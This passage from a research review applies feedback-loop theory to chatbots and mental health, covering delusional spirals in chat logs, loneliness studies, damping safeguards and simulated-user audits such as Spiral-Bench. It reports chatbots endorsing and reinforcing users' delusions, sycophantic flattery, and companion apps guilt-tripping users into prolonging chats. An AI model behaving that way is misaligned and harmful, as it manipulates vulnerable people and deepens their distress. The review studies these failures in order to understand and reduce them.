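In the last two rows, cutting the chatbot's influence on the user lowers the gain only from 0.90 to 0.82, whereas cutting its influence on itself lowers it to 0.47. Both rows keep the average rates fixed, but in a real conversation either cut would also make delusional messages rarer, which would reduce the gain further. The narrower loop gain used for short chats, which counts only influence that passes to the other party and back, is 0.36. That is higher than the 0.19 from Heffner and colleagues' five-minute conversations, although their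 figure is for tone rather than belief.

The gain of 0.90 is approximate. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the strength of chatbot self-influence is 1.05 to 1.44, and varying only that strength across the interval changes the gain from 0.79 to 1.01. The strength also varies between the participants' chatbots, and at one standard deviation above the average, the gain is 1.14.

Even with a gain above 1, growth must eventually stop, because at most 100% of messages can be delusional. To find where it would stop, we treated each party's rate as steady and ignored chance fluctuations. The average estimates give only one resting state, in which about 6% of the user's messages and 12% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion. Raising the chatbot's self-influence by one standard deviation adds a second resting state, at about 16% for the user and 93% for the chatbot. This resembles the tipping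 points in the belief models, except that here mainly the chatbot stays at a high rate.

The calculation also shows that the observed average rates are not an equilibrium, because users and chatbots with average estimates would settle at less than half those rates. The averages presumably mix many conversations that have little or no delusion with a few that are full of it, so the gain within any one conversation could be well above or below 0.90.

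The calculation also assumes that each party sends one message per turn, but the chatbots sent about 16% more messages than the users. The model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, although both ChatGPT's memory and users can carry material from one conversation to the next. For example, one participant had the chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new chat after another. The chatbot's influence on itself may therefore last longer than estimated.

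The labels describe what a message endorses, not how firmly the user believes it or how the user feels. Human raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for chatbots', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All 19 participants had come to harm and were willing to share their logs, so the gain for an ordinary user could be much lower. Most of the identified models were GPT-4o, which is two years old, and the logs contain too little from GPT-5 for a separate estimate.

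### What is left of each account

Television once supplied the content of some delusions, but chatbots seem to have done more than that for these 19 people. The chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did, and their messages helped to predict what users wrote next. That prediction could still reflect beliefs the users already held. However, the chatbots also kept developing their own earlier messages, which has no parallel in the history of radio and television.

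The evidence supports a more moderate version, in which the user's vulnerability largely determines who is at risk. Bergson and colleagues found many more patients with existing symptoms than patients in whom a chatbot had started new ones. Users in the logs also differ widely before any influence builds up. A user one standard deviation below the average would begin with a 2% chance of writing a delusional message, and one a standard deviation above it with a 12% chance. Since the gain rises with these rates, the same chatbot could be nearly harmless to the first user and dangerous to the second.

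Influence does seem to run in both directions, as Dohnány and colleagues proposed, but the mutual reinforcement account appears to put the emphasis in the wrong place. In these estimates, most of the persistence of delusional talk comes from the chatbot staying consistent with its own earlier messages. Fairly little comes from the chatbot influencing the user, who then influences the chatbot in turn. Sycophancy, the usual explanation, concerns how a chatbot responds to the user, so a chatbot that stopped flattering users altogether could still carry on with a delusion it had endorsed 20 messages earlier.

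The lack of self-influence is a weakness of the two-equation model and of the simulated bots built by Chandra and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues. A fixed gain would not fit these conversations either, because the gain roughly triples between a sober conversation and one at the average rates. Feedback analysis is still useful for these conversations if it includes the chatbot's memory of its own words and lets the gain change with the state of the conversation.

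The logs cannot show what was happening to these people away from the screen. Psychiatrists at UCSF and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to López González. If sleeplessness and early symptoms regularly came before the chatbot's first delusional reply, the case that illness started the escalation would be much stronger, even if the chatbot then kept the delusion going.

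## Whether heavy use feeds on itself over weeks and months

If loneliness leads people to chat more, and chatting more leaves them lonelier, the two form a feedback loop in which each cycle takes weeks or months. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* calls this risk a "vicious circle" in which companion apps attract people with limited social networks, heavy use further reduces their contact with others, and they end up lonelier. Chat logs alone don't show whether loneliness brought a user back the next day.

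Loneliness can make heavy use feed on itself only if lonely people chat more and chatting makes them lonelier. If chatting relieves loneliness instead, the loop is corrective, because a lonely week leads to more chatting, which removes the reason to chat.

Another explanation, which involves no loop, is that some people are lonelier than others for years and may also use chatbots more. Suppose that at every survey, one person scores 6 for loneliness and reports five hours of chatbot use a week, while another scores 2 and reports one hour. Loneliness in January would then predict use in June, and use in January would predict loneliness in June, even though neither person had changed.

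### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers had recruited 2,539 people, most of whom did not finish. They assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of daily conversation. The versions were text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, and a more engaging voice. The conversations were personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as getting help with a budget) or on any topic the participant liked.

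Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes in total, while a few used it far more. The heaviest users socialised less and grew more dependent over the month.

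The second finding is a correlation because participants chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose flatmate moves out in week two will see fewer people and have more evenings to fill with ChatGPT. Some of the differences also existed before the trial, since people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotion in their conversations.

Phang and colleagues also summarise an analysis that adjusted for time spent, in which voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. That adjustment weakens the protection that randomisation gives against existing differences between the groups. For example, if talking to ChatGPT is pleasant enough that anyone might do it for an hour, but only very lonely people type for that long, then among hour-long users the text group would be lonelier even if neither version affected anyone.

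OpenAI had made the engaging voice more expressive than the neutral one, and software detected more emotional cues in its replies. The software found no clear increase in emotional cues in what users said back, which suggests that users may not have become more expressive in response.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway. Other trials did include people who didn't use a chatbot. In one with 300 first-semester students, described in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student every day for two weeks. It fell by about 2% both among those who messaged a chatbot and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

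A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. It also cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among students with a wellness app called Flourish than among students without it. None of these comparisons found that a chatbot made the average person lonelier. Over a few weeks, chatbot use seems either to have no effect on most people's loneliness or to reduce it slightly.

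### A small group of heavy users

A loop could still run away in a few people without showing up in the averages. Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues ran software over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to detect cues such as affection or requests for support. They focused on power users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of voice messages on at least one day. For most of the about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, the software detected a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and for a few people, more than half of all conversations contained a given cue.

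Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) also classed only 2.9% of conversations as emotional. Users' messages in these conversations tended to be slightly more positive at the end than at the beginning, which counts against a typical downward spiral within a chat. Anthropic did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so the study does not show whether a slower loop develops over weeks or months.

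OpenAI followed its power users for about three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose. Some would rise by chance even if nobody's habits were changing. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives explained the other increases.

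If heavy emotional use generally fed on itself, upward trends should have been common in this group. However, people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so a return to their ordinary habits could have masked some growth. Also, a user whose escalation had already reached saturation would show a flat trend, just like a user who had never escalated.

### Turning the warmth up and down

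The four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to changing a gain directly. They set the warmth by altering the model's internal activity with an adjustable multiplier. At −1, the model avoided a relationship with the user, and at +1 it sought one by joking, claiming feelings and disclosing things about itself. The multiplier is more like a setting for how strongly the chatbot draws people back than like the mirroring strength *m*, because it did not depend on the user's mood. Participants talked with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

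| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No difference |
| Social health after the month | No significant difference |

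(Points are on scales from 0 to 100.)

The warmer versions lost much of their appeal but still left people wanting more companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of individuals came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They regard this pattern as a sign of dependence, and estimate that it appeared in one additional person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

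Sadness at the end of conversations also grew over the month, by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, which is a simpler explanation for it than a feedback loop building up.

The design also kept the loop open, because participants had the same schedule however much they wanted to talk, so wanting more could not lead to using more. Engineers often open a loop deliberately to get a clean estimate of one part of it. Here that part is the effect of exposure on desire, and the estimate is one of the best in this field because Kirk and colleagues assigned the exposure at random. The estimate cannot show what would happen if people were free to act on the desire.

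People who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional talkers were no worse off, while the political talkers were better off. This suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though Kirk and colleagues did not assign people at random between the two studies.

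Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Talking to an AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues also reanalysed the 28-day OpenAI trial and found that preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when conversations turned personal. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experience influences later choices. Path dependence does not imply that a preference keeps growing, since it can shift once and then stay the same.

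Some companion apps try to keep users from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six apps. The apps responded to roughly four in ten with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for going. In experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. By prolonging conversations, these tactics give the faster feedback loops more turns to run. But they also made people more inclined to give up the app, so over several months the tactics might reduce use.

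### Following people for a year

The most direct evidence for a vicious circle comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries up to four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and increased use preceded greater isolation.

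A reinforcing loop does not always grow, though. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% of participants were using chatbots socially in each survey, and that average use did not change significantly over the year. If the gain were above 1 for most of these people, average use should have climbed.

The link from use to isolation is also fragile. It rests on a single question about feeling isolated, and it was no longer significant when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is part of a more stable self-image, which a chatbot would be less likely to change. If so, the loop would affect a passing feeling but not a stable trait, which is less alarming than "vicious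 circle" suggests. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered a second about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second. Intensive use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, and heavy users also spent less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of engagement reinforce one another, and that the results are consistent with chatbots displacing human company.

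The survey figures are clearer evidence that heavy use persists than that it feeds on itself. All else being equal, a user whose intensity was one standard deviation above average at the first survey was 0.43 standard deviations above average at the second. This coefficient compares each person with the rest of the sample at each survey, so it would be the same if everyone's use had doubled. A quarter of those who took the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether.

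The evidence that chatbot use displaces time with other people is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues asked about that time only in the second survey, so they can show that heavy users spent less time with others than light users did, but not that heavy users' time with others had fallen. The relevant well-being score came from the same survey as the measure of sustained use, so unhappiness could have led to the use.

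Even if the whole association is causal, it is weak. One extra standard deviation of intensity of use was associated with about 0.08 standard deviations less well-being, counting both the direct path and the one through less human company. If 43% of a rise in use and 70% of a fall in well-being carry over to the following year (the second figure is our guess), each standard deviation of lost well-being would have to raise use by more than two standard deviations for the loop gain to reach 1. That seems implausible for the average user, though it could be true for someone with nobody else to talk to.

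Another way to deal with lasting differences between people is to compare changes instead of levels. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this with Reddit posts, matching companion users with similar non-users. Relative to the comparison group, the companion users' posts came to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the sample as nearly 2,000 Replika users, with posts from a year before and a year after each person first mentioned it. The method accounts for differences that were there all along, but not for an event around the time someone starts using Replika, such as a divorce that both leads them to it and makes their posts sadder.

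Lasting differences between users seem to matter a good deal. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but factors including neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did.

A loop could also run too fast for these surveys to detect. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. When people reported more problematic internet use than they usually did, they also reported more loneliness in the same survey, but neither predicted the other 6 or 12 months later. If chatbots resemble the rest of the internet in this respect, a period of problematic use and loneliness might build up and fade between surveys, and weekly measurements would be better at detecting it.

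### When the user configures the companion

A companion could also harm some people and help others, with little effect on the average. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI companions. They propose that the companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it, so it can give one person relief and deepen another's distress.

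Their explanation involves a loop in which people in this community write their companion's persona, exchange advice on prompts and adjust the settings until the partner feels right, then take comfort from replies they have partly designed. In control terms, such a user chooses how the companion will correct her. A friend might tell her that she is being unfair to her sister, but a companion she has told to take her side probably will not.

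If a user is more likely to ask for sympathy when she is already low, the companion mirrors her more and the loop gain rises just when she needs damping. She could also make requests that add damping, for example by asking the companion on a good day to challenge her whenever she talks about cutting people off.

Interviews cannot establish that amplification happens. Someone with supportive friends may flourish with a companion but would perhaps have flourished without one, so the divergent outcomes could again reflect lasting differences between people. Phang and colleagues found little evidence of amplification among ChatGPT users. Power users who had written custom instructions triggered the emotional detectors about as often as those who had not. In the trial, participants with high initial dependence became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text, which is the opposite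 of amplification, though that analysis also adjusted for time spent. But many custom instructions have nothing to do with emotion, and few ChatGPT users are in love with it, so amplification could still occur among people like those Pang and colleagues interviewed.

### Retraining on approval

In the slowest loop, users' approval shapes the next version of the model. Kirk and colleagues found that the relationship-seeking versions had a large advantage at the first session but had lost most of it by the twentieth. Developers typically collect people's preferences from single interactions, so they could unintentionally overestimate how much users value warmth in the long run.

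Models have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 of them, released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28 on their multiplier, below the setting of around 0.5 at which attachment peaked. A loop driven by approval would produce this trend, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

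The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to cause, is a better-documented example, but it covers only one cycle of the loop. OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could learn whether users accustomed to flattery would have rated the next version in a way that made it even more flattering. There is no evidence that the ratings would have corrected the problem without OpenAI stepping in.

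Users' attachment can also make such a decision hard to sustain. Pang and colleagues recount that when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users responded with grief like that of losing a human partner. Their backlash helped bring the feature back for existing users. The loop did close in this case, because the attachment the product had created helped restore the feature. But this returned users to the relationship they already had, which is closer to holding a set point than to escalating.

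### Growth or a lasting difference

No study described here shows heavy use feeding on itself, growing from one round to the next. To show this, researchers would need to find use and loneliness raising each other in the same people over several rounds, without the effect fading, and rule out other causes. Folk and Dunn found links in both directions, but average use stayed flat. Kirk and colleagues ruled out other causes but held the amount of use fixed.

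Lasting differences between people cannot explain everything either. Kirk and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assigned exposure at random, so the chatbot caused their participants' greater desire for AI company. No one has proven that this desire leads to enough extra use, and the extra use to enough extra loneliness, to keep the process going.

The two explanations are also compatible. As in the two-equation model, a loop that settles still magnifies any constant push. With a gain of 0.3, a person whose circumstances make them somewhat lonely would settle about 43% further above their ordinary level than they would without the loop. In a survey, they would look like someone who had always been lonelier than others, even though a chatbot caused part of the difference.

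Randomly assigning how much people use chatbots could separate these possibilities. A trial could recruit heavy users who want to cut down, give half of them a daily limit for two months, then lift it and keep measuring loneliness every week. If the loneliness reflects only lasting differences between people, the limit should have little effect. If a settling loop is adding to it, loneliness should fall under the limit and return afterwards. If loneliness fell and stayed down after the limit was lifted, that would point to two resting states, and a temporary break could have a lasting benefit.

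## Whether safeguards that act as damping work

A daily limit would interrupt a feedback loop from outside. Developers can also try to build damping into the chatbot itself, so that the conversation can continue. If control theory is useful here, designs based on it should do better than a one-line instruction to stay calm and not copy the user's mood, which takes no theory to write.

### Limiting how closely a chatbot copies its user

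Brandt had 162 Americans chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For one group, Brandt's program prompted the model to match the style of each user message on eight scales, such as informality and sentence length. For the other group, the model had a fixed instruction to keep its own consistent, friendly style.

Brandt then replayed users' recorded messages through several rules that limit copying. A cap restricts how far the chatbot's style can move in one turn. A moving average sets the new style halfway between the chatbot's last style and the user's current one. A dead band ignores small differences, though it changed almost nothing at the setting tested. The table compares full copying, no copying, and the moving average combined with the cap.

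| Rule | Match with the user's style | Chatbot's consistency from turn to turn |
|---|---|---|
| Copy fully | 1.000 | 0.542 |
| Average, then cap | 0.829 | 0.878 |
| Never adapt | 0.079 | 1.000 |

(A score of 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.)

The combined rule reduces the match by 17% and raises consistency by 62%. It also cuts jumps between formal, neutral and informal language from 25% of turns to 9%. Brandt found the same trade-off in three public collections of dialogue, where the match often fell by more.

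These scores describe the rules' target styles. When GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote actual replies for 25 of the replayed sessions, the combined rule raised consistency by only 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.34 in the calculation. The scores also measure the chatbot's style, not anyone's mood. As Brandt acknowledges, the replayed users could not react to the new replies, so the experiment did not test the full feedback loop.

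The two-equation model gives a rough idea of what would happen if the example chatbot averaged its last tone with the tone it would otherwise take. After a shock of 10, the user's distress falls to 7.2, 5.8, 4.9 and 4.2 on successive turns, instead of 8.4, 7.1, 5.9 and 5.0. Averaging makes the chatbot slower to pick up the user's gloom but also slower to drop it, so distress is lower at first and higher from the eighth turn onwards. The total over all turns is exactly the same. The loop still stops settling when mirroring exceeds 1.33.

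A cap on the change per turn has a similar weakness, because if a user's low mood lasts, the chatbot will become just as gloomy, only later. Brandt also tested a version with a leash, which limits how far the chatbot's style can move from normal. A leash on tone would be a form of saturation, so it would limit how far an escalation could go. But the strongest damping comes from not adapting at all, which was the aim of the fixed instruction. The more elaborate rules help keep some rapport, but Brandt's results give no reason to expect them to calm a user better than that instruction would.

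### A regulator outside the model

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, puts the damping in a separate program. A small language model rates each incoming message for intensity, from 0 to 1, and for valence, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A fixed formula then updates a number called arousal:

new arousal = old arousal + g × intensity × max(0, −valence) − d

Only negative messages raise arousal, because the third factor is zero for all others. The constant *g* sets how strongly the program reacts, and *d* is how much arousal falls each turn. Sharma has not published either value, so this example uses 0.3 and 0.08. A message with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.75 then raises arousal by 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, and four of them raise it from 0 to 0.40. If the user then apologises, arousal falls to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.16 over the next three turns. When arousal is high, or after a single very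 hostile message, the program instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and not to mirror hostility, and makes the model's choice of words less random.

Early versions failed to de-escalate when they should have. The first ignored valence, so it treated a heartfelt apology as more pressure and raised arousal. After Sharma fixed this, arousal fell after an apology, but the replies stayed defensive because the main model received no signal that the quarrel was over. Sharma added a message saying so, but it began to appear during ongoing attacks. The current version sends it only if the user's latest message is not negative, though it can still misclassify a hostile message written in a friendly tone.

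Sharma gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 17 single messages, mostly provocations, and five scripted ten-turn conversations, with no real users involved. The same four models judged every reply on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive). On the single messages, replies were calmer with the regulator in 15 of the 16 pairings of replying model and judging model, and significantly so in 13. The average improvement was 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61 for Claude, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm.

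Sharma compared the regulated models with the same models under an ordinary assistant prompt. Sharma plans to compare the regulator with a fixed instruction to stay calm but has not yet done so. Sharma predicts that a fixed instruction will either wear off under sustained attack or leave the model too flat to warm up after an apology. Sharma also argues that the rise and fall of arousal already shows that the regulator is more than a fixed instruction. But the formula guarantees that arousal falls once the attacks stop, whatever the main model writes. In the two scripts that end with an apology, Gemini's regulated replies averaged 1.00 even during the attack, so they had nothing to recover from. The main result comes from single messages, which give arousal no time to build up.

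A practice run provides a rough substitute for the missing comparison, because a bug stopped valence from reaching the formula and the regulator never activated. The system still met its targets with only calm default instructions, a modest description of the system and less randomness in its wording. The run used development models, but it suggests that a plain instruction could account for much of the benefit.

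The formula is also poorly suited to the conversations that cause the most concern. Grief is intense and negative, so it would raise arousal just as an insult does. A user elated by an imaginary discovery writes positive messages, which would leave arousal at zero no matter how long the delusional spiral lasted.

### A companion's mood on a spring

The most literal use of damping comes from a company that makes AI companions. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, audit an older design in which the companion's own mood moves like a weight on a spring:

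mass × acceleration of mood = push from events − k × (mood − resting mood) − b × speed of mood

The mass makes the mood slow to change, and the spring, of strength *k*, pulls it back to a resting level that depends on the companion's personality. The damping is *b*. If b² is at least 4 × mass × k, a displaced mood released from rest returns without swinging past its resting level. When the mass and *k* are both 1, *b* must be at least 2 to prevent overshoot.

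The audit found that the program did not follow its own equation. To save computing time, it skipped ahead between events using a simple exponential decay, which ignores how fast the mood is already changing. This shortcut made a worsening mood start improving at once, when under the equation it would get a little worse before recovering. The two results differed by up to 0.335 on a scale from −1 to 1. With moderate input, the mood was stuck at the end of its scale 12% of the time, above the researchers' limit of 5%.

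Another part of the program was supposed to pull the mood towards remembered feelings. It calculated the direction once and then pushed that way for eight seconds, so the mood could pass its target and keep accelerating. A correction that responds to a mood that has already changed has the same fault. Because of these failures, the researchers did not go on to test whether this engine improved replies.

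They did test an earlier step, which was to describe the companion's mood in the model's instructions. When the model also had an organised memory of past conversations, the description brought no detectable benefit on any of five measures. When it had only the raw history, the description helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 stay in character and follow the user's preferred style, but lowered Gemini's emotional intelligence score by 0.35 points out of 5.

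A newer design tracks the user's mood and its trend instead. Fang and colleagues compared it with a plain average of the last three mood readings, using the 60 scenarios where the two led to different replies. The newer design won 12, lost 20 and had no clear result in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The organised memory alone raised emotional intelligence scores from 3.70 to 4.12 across four models. Language models judged all these replies, and nobody measured users' moods. Still, the results don't support adding simulated dynamics to a good record of what the user has said.

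### Emotional instability in the model itself

Sometimes the chatbot needs damping. In *Gemma Needs Help*, repeated rejection led a Gemma model to produce frustrated outbursts. Most of these disappeared when the researchers hid the model's earlier replies or replaced the rejections with neutral prompts. The layout of the chat made little difference. When the researchers pasted the whole history into one message, 77% of replies still scored at least 5 out of 10 for frustration by the eighth turn.

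More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models behaved similarly before they were trained as assistants. That training increased expressed frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

Hiding a chatbot's earlier replies from it reduces self-influence, but also makes it repeat itself and lose track of the conversation. The study tested three remedies that keep the history intact.

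| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Reassuring instructions with every message | Average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2.0 in three-turn conversations, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more |
| Training on calm replies alone | No improvement |
| Training on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply | Replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3% |

The successful method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour one reply in each pair over the other. The training used only number puzzles, yet it also worked on other kinds of question and did not lower scores in mathematics, science or emotional understanding. The plain instruction helped a good deal here, but training helped much more. The researchers did not test the instruction and the hidden replies under the same conditions, so those two cannot be compared fairly.

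Training made the spiral harder to enter but not much easier to leave. In this respect, the spiral resembles the second resting state in the belief models. When the researchers started models partway through an extremely frustrated reply and let them continue, the retrained Gemma still scored 5 or more in 38% of the continuations, and no model recovered consistently.

The study involved no distressed people, and frustration over a puzzle is very different from delusion, but its method would transfer easily. In the donated chat logs, the chatbots' influence on themselves was the largest estimated pathway for delusional talk. A researcher could take such a conversation, replace the chatbot's delusional replies with neutral summaries, and count how often the next reply endorses the delusion. If the count fell sharply, editing the history would be a promising way to provide protection that a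 plain instruction does not.

### What OpenAI has changed

On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). In the loop model, a break lets the user's mood recover without the chatbot's influence, but it doesn't change the transcript. If the user returns to the same chat, everything the chatbot said before is still part of the model's input. Suggesting a new chat as well as a break would address both the user's mood and the transcript, provided stored memory did not bring the old material back. Memory settings therefore matter too, and sycophancy was lower in the PersistBench tests when memory was switched off.

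Session length may also be the wrong trigger for reminders. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. Someone who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes each time might never see a reminder. There seems to be no public trial of whether the reminders shorten sessions or improve mood.

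Another measure replaces the model in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the switch happens message by message and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Switching this quickly avoids the long delays that make corrections oscillate. But the second model continues a transcript that the first one wrote, and the first may take over again a message later. No model in the Gemma results reliably recovered from a bad start, which is a reason to test how well the second model does after a switch.

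OpenAI has also retrained its models to recognise distress, de-escalate and guide people towards professional care. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes this work and treats emotional reliance on AI as a safety concern alongside psychosis and self-harm. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates for risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues. This makes sense from a control point of view, because slow escalation may never produce a single alarming message. A system that accumulates evidence must also discard it at the right time, which took Sharma three attempts.

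### Audits with simulated users

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, is the most careful outside test of ChatGPT. It covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5. Kimi K2, another language model, simulated a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT app and graded each reply. The team also ran the same test through the API, the connection that software developers use.

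In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn. Through the API, GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour as in the app and referred users to outside help about one-fortieth as often. Anyone who tested only the API would therefore have misjudged how the app behaved for the public.

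GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help at about the same average rate in the app, but the average hides a difference in timing. GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more and more as the conversation went on. This timing is particularly informative about damping, because referrals that increase as trouble builds are corrective, and referrals that taper off leave the later turns with less damping than the early ones.

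Even GPT-5, the better model, responded oddly in one conversation. The simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while still chatting. The model replied positively and did not detect anything wrong with the story.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests from October 2025 with tests of the same GPT-5 endpoint from August. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, but by October helpful ones far outnumbered harmful ones. A stability margin measured in August would no longer have applied two months later. Both models are now old, and the audit used temporary chats, so it did not test memory.

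The August figures came from Spiral-Bench, the test by Sam Paech on which the audit was based. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns, and early safety scores ranged from over 86 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 to 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

A good score with one simulated user may not carry over to another. Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), a similar test by Tim Hua. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Craziness Notes* that Hua simulated people with mental health problems or in real danger, whereas Spiral-Bench simulates someone closer to an internet crackpot. The loop model would predict this difference, since the gain depends on both parties. A developer who tunes a chatbot against one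 persona may therefore leave it unstable with another.

In other tests, too, models differed widely and often reinforced delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each, and all eight tended to perpetuate delusions more than challenge them. In a later test with a simulated delusional user, described in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed the conversation down.

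Some of these designs cannot measure damping. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, built simulated users from 298 ethically difficult dialogues and found that chatbots made more mistakes as the users' emotions escalated. But the escalation follows a fixed schedule. The user begins tentatively, becomes judgmental, expresses blame or frustration, challenges the chatbot and ends in weary defiance. A soothing chatbot therefore faces the same angry user at turn 8 as a provocative one. The test is useful for measuring how a chatbot copes with rising emotion, but it cannot show whether the chatbot can reduce that emotion.

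Spiral-Bench and the Kirgis audit close the feedback loop by letting the simulated user react to the chatbot. But Kimi K2 generates those reactions, and nobody has calibrated them against real conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes one improvement, having human experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the automated verdicts. Experts can judge whether a simulated user seems realistic, but they can't tell how much a real user's distress would have fallen.

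### When the correction is too strong

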